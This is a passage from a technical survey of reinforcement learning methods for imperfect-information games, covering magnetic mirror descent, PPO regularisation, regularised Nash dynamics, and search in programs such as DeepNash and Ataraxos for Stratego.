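When the policy is stored in a table, a simple policy gradient rule multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta q(a)}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The step size is $\eta$, and $q(a)$ is the action's average payoff against the current opponent, which in self-play is the same policy.

Suppose the policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 1/4 on average, rock 0 and scissors −1/4, so the rule makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors earns the most, and once scissors is common, rock does. With $\eta = 1$, the policy favours paper after three updates, scissors after seven and rock again after twelve. After thirteen updates it plays rock 81 percent of the time, and its exploitability has risen from 0.25 to 0.66.

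More updates do not bring the policy closer to equilibrium, as measured by the product of the three moves' probabilities. This product has its maximum, 1/27, at equilibrium, where each probability is 1/3. The multiplication in each update leaves the product unchanged because the three moves' payoffs add up to zero. The policy earns zero against itself, and $e^y$ is never less than $1 + y$, so the probabilities add up to at least 1 before rescaling. Dividing each probability by that sum lowers the product unless all three moves earn the same, so every other update takes the policy further from equilibrium by this measure. With very small steps, the product barely changes, and the policy circles the equilibrium at an almost constant distance.

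The average policy over many such small steps does approach equal thirds. But an average is awkward to extract from networks, as with Deep CFR, so a method whose last iterate converges would be more convenient.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, studied an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. At each information state, it chooses the next policy by

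$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a) - \alpha\, D(\pi, \rho) - \frac{D(\pi, \pi_t)}{\eta} \right\}.$$

The first term is the expected payoff. The second penalises distance from a reference policy $\rho$, the magnet, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of its pull. The third penalises distance from the current policy, so a smaller $\eta$ means a smaller step. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

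$$D(\pi, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If the magnet is equal thirds, the divergence is 0.06 for a policy that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, and 0.99 for one that plays rock 98 percent of the time.

The maximisation has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left( \pi_t(a)\, \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q(a)} \right)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

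With $\alpha = 0$, this update is the rule that went in circles. With a uniform magnet, which gives every action the same probability, the factor $\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}$ cancels out, and the exponent $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ flattens the policy a little at every step. In rock-paper-scissors with $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, when the policy is close to equal thirds, each update shrinks its distance to that point by about 23 percent. Thirteen updates from the same starting policy reduce exploitability to about 0.01.

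The policy still spirals outwards if the pull is too weak for the step size. When the policy is near equal thirds, $\alpha$ must exceed about 0.155 for $\eta = 1$, but only about 0.017 for $\eta = 0.1$.

Sokota and colleagues found that the algorithm was competitive with CFR when run as ordinary self-play learning with a table. It also did well with neural networks in 3×3 dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe.

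### The resemblance to PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method from 2017, is a standard choice for single-player problems. It plays a batch of games with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$ of each action taken, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average in that situation. It then adjusts the network's parameters to increase

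$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \min\left( r\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A} \right) \right] + \alpha H(\pi_\theta), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Clipping limits the size of each policy update. Suppose an action had probability 0.30 before the update and a positive advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising its probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective any further.

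$H$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, and $\alpha H$ is an entropy bonus. With $n$ actions, the divergence from a uniform policy equals $\ln n - H(\pi)$, so adding $\alpha H$ to the objective has the same effect as subtracting $\alpha$ times the divergence from a uniform magnet. PPO with an entropy bonus therefore has all three parts of magnetic mirror descent, but it controls the step by clipping instead of a divergence.

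PPO had a reputation for failing in games with hidden information, probably in part because the usual default entropy bonus is too small for them. In tests by Rudolph and colleagues, entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability, while the defaults in seven widely used software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults suit single-player problems, where the best policy usually does not need to randomise.

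### The price of regularisation

A fixed magnet damps the cycling but also changes where the policy settles. State A, the two-action game from the discussion of shared network inputs, gives the row player 9 if both players pick their first action, 1 if both pick their second and −3 otherwise. Its value is 0, and in the Nash equilibrium each player picks the first action with probability 1/4. With a uniform magnet, both players instead settle where each action's probability is proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. This is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players sometimes pick inferior actions, but less often the worse those actions are.

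| Weight $\alpha$ | Probability of the first row | Row player's loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0 |

With a weight of 4, the row player does slightly worse than by tossing a coin, which loses 1. The weight's effect depends on its size relative to the payoffs, which span 12 points here. A weight of 1 therefore corresponds to about 0.17 in a game where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. This value is within the range that Rudolph and colleagues found best, so the bias is not negligible at useful settings.

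One way to reduce the bias from regularisation is to shrink $\alpha$ during training. The step size has to shrink too, since weak regularisation can only counteract small steps. If $\alpha$ falls too fast, the cycling returns before the policy gets close to equilibrium, and if it falls too slowly, much of the bias remains when training ends.

The other solution keeps $\alpha$ fixed and changes the magnet. Training first runs with a uniform magnet until the policies converge, then starts again with those policies as the new magnets. The next table shows the effect in state A with $\alpha = 1$.

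| Round | First row | First column | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.207 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.223 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.253 | 0.024 |

The penalty's weight stays constant, but the magnet, the policy it pulls towards, keeps moving closer to equilibrium. At equilibrium, the magnet and the trained policy are identical, so the penalty is zero.

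### Regularised Nash dynamics and DeepNash

In 2022, DeepMind used a moving magnet to train DeepNash, a program for Stratego, where the aim is to capture the opponent's hidden flag. The method, regularised Nash dynamics, changes the rewards instead of the policy update. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give player $i$ the reward

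$$r_i - \alpha \ln \frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \alpha \ln \frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

A player loses reward for playing an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The policies then follow replicator dynamics, which make actions with above-average payoffs more likely, until they reach the modified game's single fixed point. That point becomes the reference policy for the next round.

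Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where both players should choose heads half the time. The reference policies start at 99.9 percent heads, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. After one round, the player trying to match chooses heads 89.6 percent of the time and the other player 26.3 percent, and further rounds bring both closer to half.

For Stratego, a convolutional network learned both how to arrange the pieces at the start and how to move them. Its input described the board, what was publicly known about each piece and the last 40 moves. Because a softmax leaves a small probability on every bad move, the researchers removed low probabilities during a final stage of training and filtered out obvious mistakes during play.

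In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games site and won 42. It came third in both the site's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking. It won over 97 percent of its games against earlier Stratego programs, which had only reached amateur level. With only 50 matches against humans, its true win rate against them is uncertain, at roughly 71 to 93 percent. The results also do not show how exploitable the policy was, because measuring that requires a best response, which would take too much computation in Stratego. Ataraxos, a later program that combines regularised self-play with search during play, has since reached superhuman level.

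### Resetting the magnet with PPO

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, kept DeepNash's rounds but trained the policy with PPO. The penalty is part of the policy's objective, as in magnetic mirror descent:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ R_i \right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[ D\big( \pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \rho_i(\cdot \mid s) \big) \right],$$

where $R_i$ is the player's payoff in a game and $s$ ranges over the information states that come up in self-play. After a fixed number of updates, usually 10,000, the current policy becomes the new reference. The program differs from ordinary PPO self-play by about 20 lines of code. (Yu and colleagues proved convergence only for an idealised version that solves each round exactly.)

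Yu and colleagues first varied the weight $\alpha$ in Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em. NashPG, regularised Nash dynamics and magnetic mirror descent all reached their lowest exploitability at intermediate weights. When the weight was too small, random errors in the updates prevented the policy from settling. When it was too large, magnetic mirror descent remained far from equilibrium. NashPG and regularised Nash dynamics, which use a moving reference, were still stable but did not get close enough to equilibrium in the time available. A weight of 0.2 worked well for all three methods, and the researchers used it in the other games.

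NashPG reached low exploitability in all four games where it could be measured exactly, though in Kuhn poker it was no better than the alternatives. In three larger games, the methods' final policies played each other. NashPG beat magnetic mirror descent by 0.111 per game in heads-up no-limit hold'em, with a standard deviation of 0.023 over five runs. In liar's dice and Battleship its leads were only 0.008 and 0.004, both within one standard deviation of zero. Magnetic mirror descent kept a fixed weight of 0.2 in these tests, so the results do not show whether moving the magnet is better than shrinking the weight.

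### A magnet made of averaged parameters

Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, compared the two cures directly. Their magnet moves a little after every update instead of jumping at the end of a round. It is a second copy of the policy network, whose parameters follow those of the first:

$$\theta_{\text{mag}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\, \theta_{\text{mag}} + \tau\, \theta.$$

This is an exponential moving average, which gives older parameters progressively less weight. A small $\tau$ makes the magnet move slowly. The policy network trains with PPO plus a penalty on its divergence from the magnet.

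Averaging parameters was a poor way to obtain the average policy that CFR needs, but a magnet can use a different average. Sokota and colleagues had already tested a moving magnet in tables that combines policies by multiplying powers of their probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging the scores that go into the softmax. If a network's scores are linear in its parameters, averaging the parameters averages the scores exactly. In a deeper network it is an approximation, which should be better when the averaged parameters are similar.

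A moving magnet is expected to do better than a uniform one in games with many bad actions. A uniform magnet pulls the policy towards every action, including the bad ones. A moving magnet stops pulling towards an action once the policy has stopped using it, but still limits sudden swings between good actions.

To test this, Maidment and colleagues took three small games: rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and Kuhn poker. They modified each game in two ways, following *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026). The forfeit version adds a forfeit action to every decision, which pays one point less than the worst ordinary result. In the control version, the player must also walk across a grid to the square for the chosen action, and forfeits if not on an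 action square when time runs out. In rock-paper-scissors, the squares are four steps away and the player has four steps, so a single wasted step means a forfeit.

Control games have far more situations than the original games, but exploitability is still easy to compute. Neither player sees the other walking, so a program can work out how often the policy reaches each square and evaluate the result in the small forfeit game.

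Each method got the same tuning budget of 700 settings, with three runs per setting. The table gives each method's mean exploitability over 24 new runs at its best setting. The uniform magnets' weight could shrink linearly or by a power law, which falls quickly at first and then slowly.

| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | Moving magnet, last policy | Moving magnet, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
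| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel, forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker, forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, control | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel, control | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
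| Kuhn poker, control | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the differences were within the noise, but the moving magnet did better when a forfeit action was added. It also did better in the other eight games and learned faster in the control games. In rock-paper-scissors it converged within 2 million steps, while the uniform magnet with a linear schedule learned almost nothing for 7 million steps.

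The policies' paths in that game show the problem with shrinking the weight. A strong uniform magnet kept the policy wandering around the grid and forfeiting. Once the magnet was weak enough for the policy to reach the squares reliably, it was also too weak to make the policy mix, and the policy settled close to a single move.

Even the best results are far from exact. A twelve-row table is enough to solve Kuhn poker, yet the best exploitability there is 0.013, about a quarter of what a player gives up by never bluffing with the Jack. The base games are also tiny, so the case for moving magnets in large games depends on most available actions in those games being bad too.

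### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether generic policy gradient methods could compete with methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Such comparisons had been unreliable because researchers measured exploitability in games as small as Leduc, or played agents against each other in larger ones. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for five games with 6 to 27 million information states: liar's dice, phantom tic-tac-toe, 3×3 dark hex, and the abrupt versions of the last two.

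The comparison covered seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, its variant phasic policy gradient (PPG), and magnetic mirror descent. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER and regularised Nash dynamics.

For each combination of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for 5,250 runs in total. They drew the settings by multiplying most default values by random powers of two, from 1/8 to 8. They then reran the five best settings for each combination with ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs, so that a setting could not win just because it was lucky in the first stage. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used a network with three layers of 512 units. The whole experiment took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

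None of the other four algorithms outperformed the generic policy gradient methods, which were about equal to each other. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did poorly except in ordinary dark hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. That game is unusual because the first player has a winning strategy that needs no randomness. The pattern was similar in matches between the trained policies.

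PSRO does not seem to fail because its best responses are trained too briefly. When Rudolph and colleagues allowed up to 20 times as many games per best response, the results got worse. In abrupt dark hex, the best tenth of settings had an exploitability of 0.75 or lower before the change and 0.93 or lower after it. At least half the settings were at the maximum of 1 in both cases. Training each response for longer leaves fewer rounds within 10 million steps.

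The authors stress that they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are variations on placing hidden pieces on a 3×3 board. They tested only one algorithm each from the fictitious play, double oracle and CFR families, which have dozens of variants, and did not test Deep CFR or DREAM. Better settings may lie outside the range they searched. Early experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking could change in longer runs. Since they expected the generic methods to win, they published every run and asked readers to examine their tuning closely.

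Yu and colleagues later replaced the learning rule inside regularised Nash dynamics with PPO and left the rest unchanged. Results got worse in the smallest games but improved greatly in the larger ones, in some cases to the level of NashPG. The original method's weak results against PPO are therefore little evidence against moving magnets.

The comparison also shows that networks are much less precise than tables in games small enough for a table. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their code, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of 0.20 in abrupt dark hex, which means that a trained opponent would win about 60 percent of games against it, and 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe. Discounted CFR, using a table and 512 sweeps through the game, reached 0.0010 and 0.0004 respectively.

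### Noise in the advantage estimate

All these versions of PPO have to estimate advantages from sampled games, and Fan and Farina found a weakness in the usual way of doing so. Generalised advantage estimation uses a value network $V$, the critic, and adds up its surprises over the rest of the game:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \left( r_{t+k} + V(x_{t+k+1}) - V(x_{t+k}) \right),$$

where $x_t$ is the true state, $r_t$ the reward and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of later surprises. Like DREAM's value network, the critic may see both players' hidden information.

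Suppose the first player in matching pennies secretly chooses heads, and the second then picks heads or tails with equal probability. The first player scores 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. A perfect critic gives the game a value of 0 before and after the first player's choice, so only the result differs from its prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate for heads is therefore always +1 or −1, although the true advantage is 0.

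In a single-player problem or a game without hidden information, this noise fades as the policy stops exploring. It remains in equilibrium play, even with better critics of the same kind, because the players keep randomising, and in a long game each later random choice adds more noise.

Fan and Farina's remedy is a critic $Q$ that predicts the value of each action separately. Let $V(x)$ now be the average of $Q(x, a)$ under the current policy. The new estimate is

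$$\hat{A}_t = Q(x_t, a_t) - V(x_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \left( r_{t+k} + V(x_{t+k+1}) - Q(x_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \right).$$

In the example, the critic correctly assigns +1 to heads by the second player and −1 to tails, so either result matches its prediction and the estimate is 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the resulting policy gradient is correct on average for any $Q$, and an accurate $Q$ makes it less noisy. Fan and Farina used $\lambda = 0.95$, which adds a small bias but reduces the noise further.

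In liar's dice, abrupt dark hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, the change lowered exploitability by more than 15 percent compared with four tuned policy gradient methods, while using about 5 percent more computation. The same method learned the three-player card game Dou Dizhu in 55 hours on four graphics processors and beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 ± 0.004 points a game. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the poker program Slumbot over a million hands, a result the authors do not consider decisive.

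The critic needs a value for every legal action, so a large choice has to be split into steps. In Dou Dizhu, this leaves at most 35 options at each step, instead of as many as 27,472 at once.

### Superhuman play in Generals.io

Straka and colleagues showed in 2026 that plain self-play can work in a large game, Generals.io. They trained their program using PPO with an entropy bonus, and the current network always played both sides. Earlier systems for real-time strategy games, such as OpenAI Five for Dota 2, also trained against stored past opponents and used hand-designed rewards. The Generals.io program's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given at the end of games that lasted hundreds of turns. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

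A network with random parameters almost never captures the enemy base on a full-size map, so it would get no useful signal. Training therefore began with the bases two to six steps apart. The distance grew in five stages, increasing each time the policy won 60 percent of its games against a random opponent. Lanier and colleagues warn that changing the starting positions can shift the equilibrium of a game with hidden information, because it changes what players should believe about what they cannot see. The last stage in Generals.io used bases at least 17 steps apart, as in the real game.

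The entropy weight started at 0.05 and decreased slowly following a power law. Straka and colleagues tried regularising towards several hand-written policies instead, but saw no improvement. They left out the penalty on distance from the previous policy that would have made the method magnetic mirror descent, and training remained stable without it. Three combinations of schedules for the step size and the entropy weight gave similar results, though each was run only once.

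They examined three other choices in more detail:

- The final program uses a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. In three large runs, this average beat the latest network at every test from round 4,000 on, by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning 59 percent of games. By round 39,000 the lead had shrunk to 32 points. Here the average only plays and does not act as a magnet.
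- The program learns from only the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. Many other moves come from games that are already decided. After 24 hours, runs that discarded some moves in this way were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of runs that used them all. The gain came from faster rounds, since progress per game turn was about the same.
- Hand-designed intermediate rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours, which fell to 90 after 48 hours. Straka and colleagues expect it to shrink further in longer runs.

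The program played on the public two-player ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, and 70 percent of its games against people in the top rating band. Over a slightly longer period, it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 games against Human.exe, the strongest program without machine learning, and 22 of 23 against the best earlier learning program, losing the other because of a connection failure.

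These results are strong evidence of superhuman play against the people and programs on the ladder. They don't show how much a best response could win at most. That amount could be calculated exactly on a 3×3 board, but Generals.io is far too large for the same calculation.

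## Improving the policy by search during play

A policy network produces its action probabilities in a few milliseconds, but most games allow several seconds per move. A program can use the remaining time for search, which is further computation on the current decision. That decision involves only one row of probabilities, so the program can correct the row as if it were in a table. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) describes search as essential to superhuman play in chess, Go and poker.

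### Why chess search fails with hidden cards

A chess program looks ahead from the current position, estimates the value of the positions it can reach, and picks the move that leads to the best one. This works because a chess position has the same value regardless of what the players might have done in other lines of play. In a card game with hidden information, an action's value also depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

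Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Jack after a check, and the first player follows the equilibrium policy that checks every hand. Betting and checking both lose 1 chip on average. The bluff does as well as checking only because the first player folds a Queen two-thirds of the time, which makes sense only because the second player also bets every King. If the second player checked Kings instead, a bet would reveal the Jack. An opponent who knew this would call with every Queen, and the bluff would always lose 2 chips. A search that considers only the Jack doesn't account for how the second player's policy with Kings affects the value of the bluff.

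Many card programs deal out the unseen cards at random and search each deal as if all cards were face up. This introduces another error, called strategy fusion, in which the search chooses a different move for each deal even though the player cannot tell the deals apart. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, and the opponent bets any card after a check. With the cards face up, the first player would call against the Jack and win 2 chips, and fold against the King and lose 1, for an average of +0.5. In the actual game, the player has to make the same choice in both cases. Calling is the better choice, and it averages 0, so the search overrates checking by half a chip.

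Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, tested such a search in Gin Rummy, where each player holds ten hidden cards. Against a fixed rule-based expert, the search won 10 percent of games with 10 playouts per move and 26 percent with 120. Their best network won 34 percent without search. When the search had access to the hidden cards, it won 41 to 85 percent with the same numbers of playouts.

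The difference between 26 and 85 percent is only an upper limit on how much the information in the hidden cards helps the search, because seeing them also removes strategy fusion. The fair search was still improving at 120 playouts, so it might have overtaken the network with more. It also dealt the unseen cards uniformly at random, ignoring what the opponent's draws and discards revealed.

### Re-solving the rest of the game

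The older remedy is to consider all possible hands together. The program first computes a public belief state, which is the probability of each combination of private cards given the public events and the policies so far. For example, suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets a third of the time with a Jack, never with a Queen, and always with a King, as one equilibrium policy does. After a check, the first player holds the Jack with probability 0.4, the Queen with probability 0.6, and never the King.

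The program then solves the rest of the game from this starting point with CFR or a similar method. In the example, this takes a six-row table, with three rows for the second player's reply to the check and three for the first player's reply to a bet. The table includes cards the second player knows they do not hold, because the right play with the Jack depends on the play with the King.

Re-solving can make a policy worse if it treats the opponent's earlier play as fixed. Under that assumption, a second player with the Queen in the example must be facing the Jack. Checking wins 1 chip, and so does betting, because the Jack folds. The solver may therefore return a policy that always bets the Queen. If the rest of the policy stays at equilibrium, a first player who switches to checking Kings and then calling earns an average of 5/3 chips with them, up from 7/6. This raises the first player's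 average result from −1/18 to +1/9 of a chip per hand.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling published a safe form of re-solving in 2014. For each card the opponent might hold, the smaller game lets the opponent either play on or take the amount they could have earned with that card against the original policy. The solver has to find a policy that doesn't let the opponent earn more with any card than before. In the example, this rules out always betting the Queen, because the opponent would earn more with the King.

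Three well-known poker programs use re-solving. DeepStack re-solves at every decision, but looks only a limited number of moves ahead and uses a network to estimate what each possible hand is worth at that point. Libratus takes its early play from a table computed for an abstraction and re-solves later parts of the hand. ReBeL, from 2020, uses re-solving both during play and to train its networks in self-play.

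In hold'em, a player can have any of 1,326 private hands, so the table for each betting situation is small. But as Sokota and colleagues point out, the work of re-solving grows with the number of private situations that fit the public record. If a game has no public information, re-solving means solving the entire game. In Stratego, each player has over $10^{33}$ possible starting arrangements, too many to enumerate. Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash to play Stratego without search because existing search techniques could not handle the game.

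One way to reduce the computation is to leave out most of these situations, so that the smaller game contains only the player's actual information state and the opponent's information states that are possible from the player's point of view. This can raise exploitability in some games, but it reliably lowered exploitability in experiments on small and medium-sized games. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) developed this line of work into Obscuro, the first superhuman program for dark chess, in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*.

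### Search as one more training step

Sokota and colleagues' 2023 method updates the policy at the current decision as a training algorithm would, instead of solving a smaller game. The program samples hidden states that fit what the player has seen, plays out each legal action from them, averages the results and updates the action probabilities once. With enough playouts, this gives the same policy as one more round of tabular training over the whole game, but the program computes only the table rows for decisions that come up in play.

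The method needs a training algorithm whose latest policy is good, which rules out ordinary CFR. For two-player zero-sum games, Sokota and colleagues used magnetic mirror descent.

The researchers tested the search on a policy that plays at random, with at most ten sampled hidden states per decision, and then trained an opponent to exploit the resulting policy. On a scale where 100 means the opponent always wins, the search reduced approximate exploitability from 74 to 50 in abrupt dark hex and from 78 to 50 in phantom tic-tac-toe. Training a network with magnetic mirror descent for 10 million steps gave much lower values, 20 and 15, without search.

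The theoretical support is weaker for zero-sum games than for cooperative ones. Sokota and colleagues proved that when all players share a goal, a small enough step never lowers their payoff. For zero-sum games, they relied on experiments in which magnetic mirror descent converged. When they added search to a trained network, they measured only match results, which tended to improve.

### How Ataraxos chooses a move

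*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of search in Ataraxos, a Stratego program. One network arranges the pieces, and another, the move network, gives move probabilities and predicts the game's result. Both learn by regularised self-play, with the regularisation and the step size shrinking together.

A third network, the belief network, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It is trained on self-play games, where the pieces' true identities are available. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. Once it has placed the opponent's only Marshal, for example, it can rule out a Marshal on the remaining squares.

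Ataraxos then chooses each move in four steps:

1. The belief network samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves. With 25 legal moves, that is 40 arrangements.
2. The program tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement. After each one, the move network plays the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. The move network estimates the value of each position reached, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program averages these values for each candidate move $a$ to get $\hat{q}(a)$.
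4. The program updates the move probabilities and draws its move from them:

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a) \propto \left( e^{\hat{q}(a)}\, \rho(a)^{\alpha}\, \pi_\theta(a)^{\beta} \right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the move network's policy. The magnet $\rho$ picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The pull towards the magnet has weight $\alpha = 0.002$, and the pull towards the network's policy is ten times as strong, with weight $\beta = 0.02$. The search averages 1.26 seconds per move on one GPU.

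Forty arrangements can be enough because the trained network already supplies a policy for all the others, which re-solving would have to compute. The playouts also avoid strategy fusion, since each simulated player acts only on its own information and so plays the same way in arrangements it cannot tell apart.

### Why the update can be bold

Suppose the network gives one of two moves a probability of 1 percent and the other 99 percent, and the magnet gives both equal probability. If the first move scores 0.1 higher in the playouts, or about five percentage points in winning chances, the search raises its probability from 1 to 59 percent. In training, the clipped objective stops rewarding an increase once the probability passes 1.2 percent.

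In training, a jump this large could spoil play at other positions, because all positions share the network's parameters. The search changes only one row, discards it after the move, and leaves the network unchanged. Sokota and colleagues add that the value estimates are more accurate during play, when the program uses far more computation on each position.

The playouts still assume that both players follow the move network, so the estimated values may be wrong against a different opponent. The pull towards the network limits how much these errors change the policy. If the program removes this pull and keeps only the magnet's weight of 0.002, a value difference of 0.01 between two otherwise equal moves gives the higher-valued one a probability of 99.3 percent.

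Sokota and colleagues measured how each part of the search affects playing strength:

| Version | Elo rating | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Playouts of 10 moves instead of 40 | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
| No pull towards the magnet | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Hidden pieces sampled as if the opponent played at random | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
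| No pull towards the network | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The full search gained 123 points, equivalent to winning about 67 percent of games against the network alone. Search without the pull towards the network made the program far weaker than no search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the move network's peculiarities. The learned beliefs seem to account for over half of the gain from search, though the intervals with and without them overlap slightly.

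The benefit of more computing time is also limited because the search imitates a single training update. More playouts make that update more accurate but do not add further updates.

### Results against people

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, or 85 percent if a draw counts as half a win. The games took place over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely keep exploiting any weakness he found. He received \$1,000 for taking part, plus \$100 for each win and \$50 for each draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of all 20 games, records that another world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered it a large handicap that the program could not adapt.

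At the Stratego World Championship in August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 championship, where Niemeijer was one of the players who beat it. The two programs have not played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

Training Ataraxos took 16 GPUs for a week, and training the belief network took another four GPUs for four days. Together they cost less than \$8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost \$3 million to \$4.5 million to train. The same design as Ataraxos also did well in the card games Hanabi and Dou Dizhu.

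In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer played the program first without search and then with it. The networks alone won 26 of 50 games against him, lost 21 and drew 3. The version with search won 31 of 50, lost 14 and drew 5, although he had by then learned about the setups that both versions used. The program's score rose from 55 to 67 percent, but with 50 games in each series, a difference of this size could be due to chance. Without search, the program also beat the players ranked third and fourth in the world, by 36 wins to 12 and 29 to 17.

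The match against Niemeijer is better evidence of a sound policy than most matches, because he had the time, money and knowledge to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos would probably have lost more than one game if it had a flaw that a top player could easily find and exploit repeatedly. But 20 games are too few to find a rare flaw, so the policy's distance from equilibrium is still unknown.

Search also makes it harder to estimate how far a program's play is from equilibrium. The usual method is to train an opponent against the program, so the program has to search at every move during training. At 1.26 seconds per move, 10 million moves by Ataraxos would take 146 days on one GPU. In the 2023 experiments, Sokota and colleagues added search to a random policy partly to make this kind of training practical.

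## Which guarantees survive the move from table to network

For a two-player zero-sum game with a tabular policy, an equilibrium exists, a policy close to it loses little, and CFR drives regret, and therefore exploitability, towards zero. The proofs of these guarantees all assume that an algorithm can set each row of the table without changing the others. A network cannot do this, so each guarantee needs a new argument.

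### An equilibrium may not exist

Nash's theorem covers players who can choose their actions with any probabilities. A network is limited to the policies its parameters can produce. Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and each always picks the action its network scores higher. In each of the four possible pairs of policies, one player loses and would win by switching, so no pair is an equilibrium.

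Bowling and Veloso (2011) point out in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* that if two programs that learn best responses converge when playing each other, they must have converged to an equilibrium. They also point out that Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and picks the best one, can produce only deterministic policies, so in many games it has no equilibrium to converge to.

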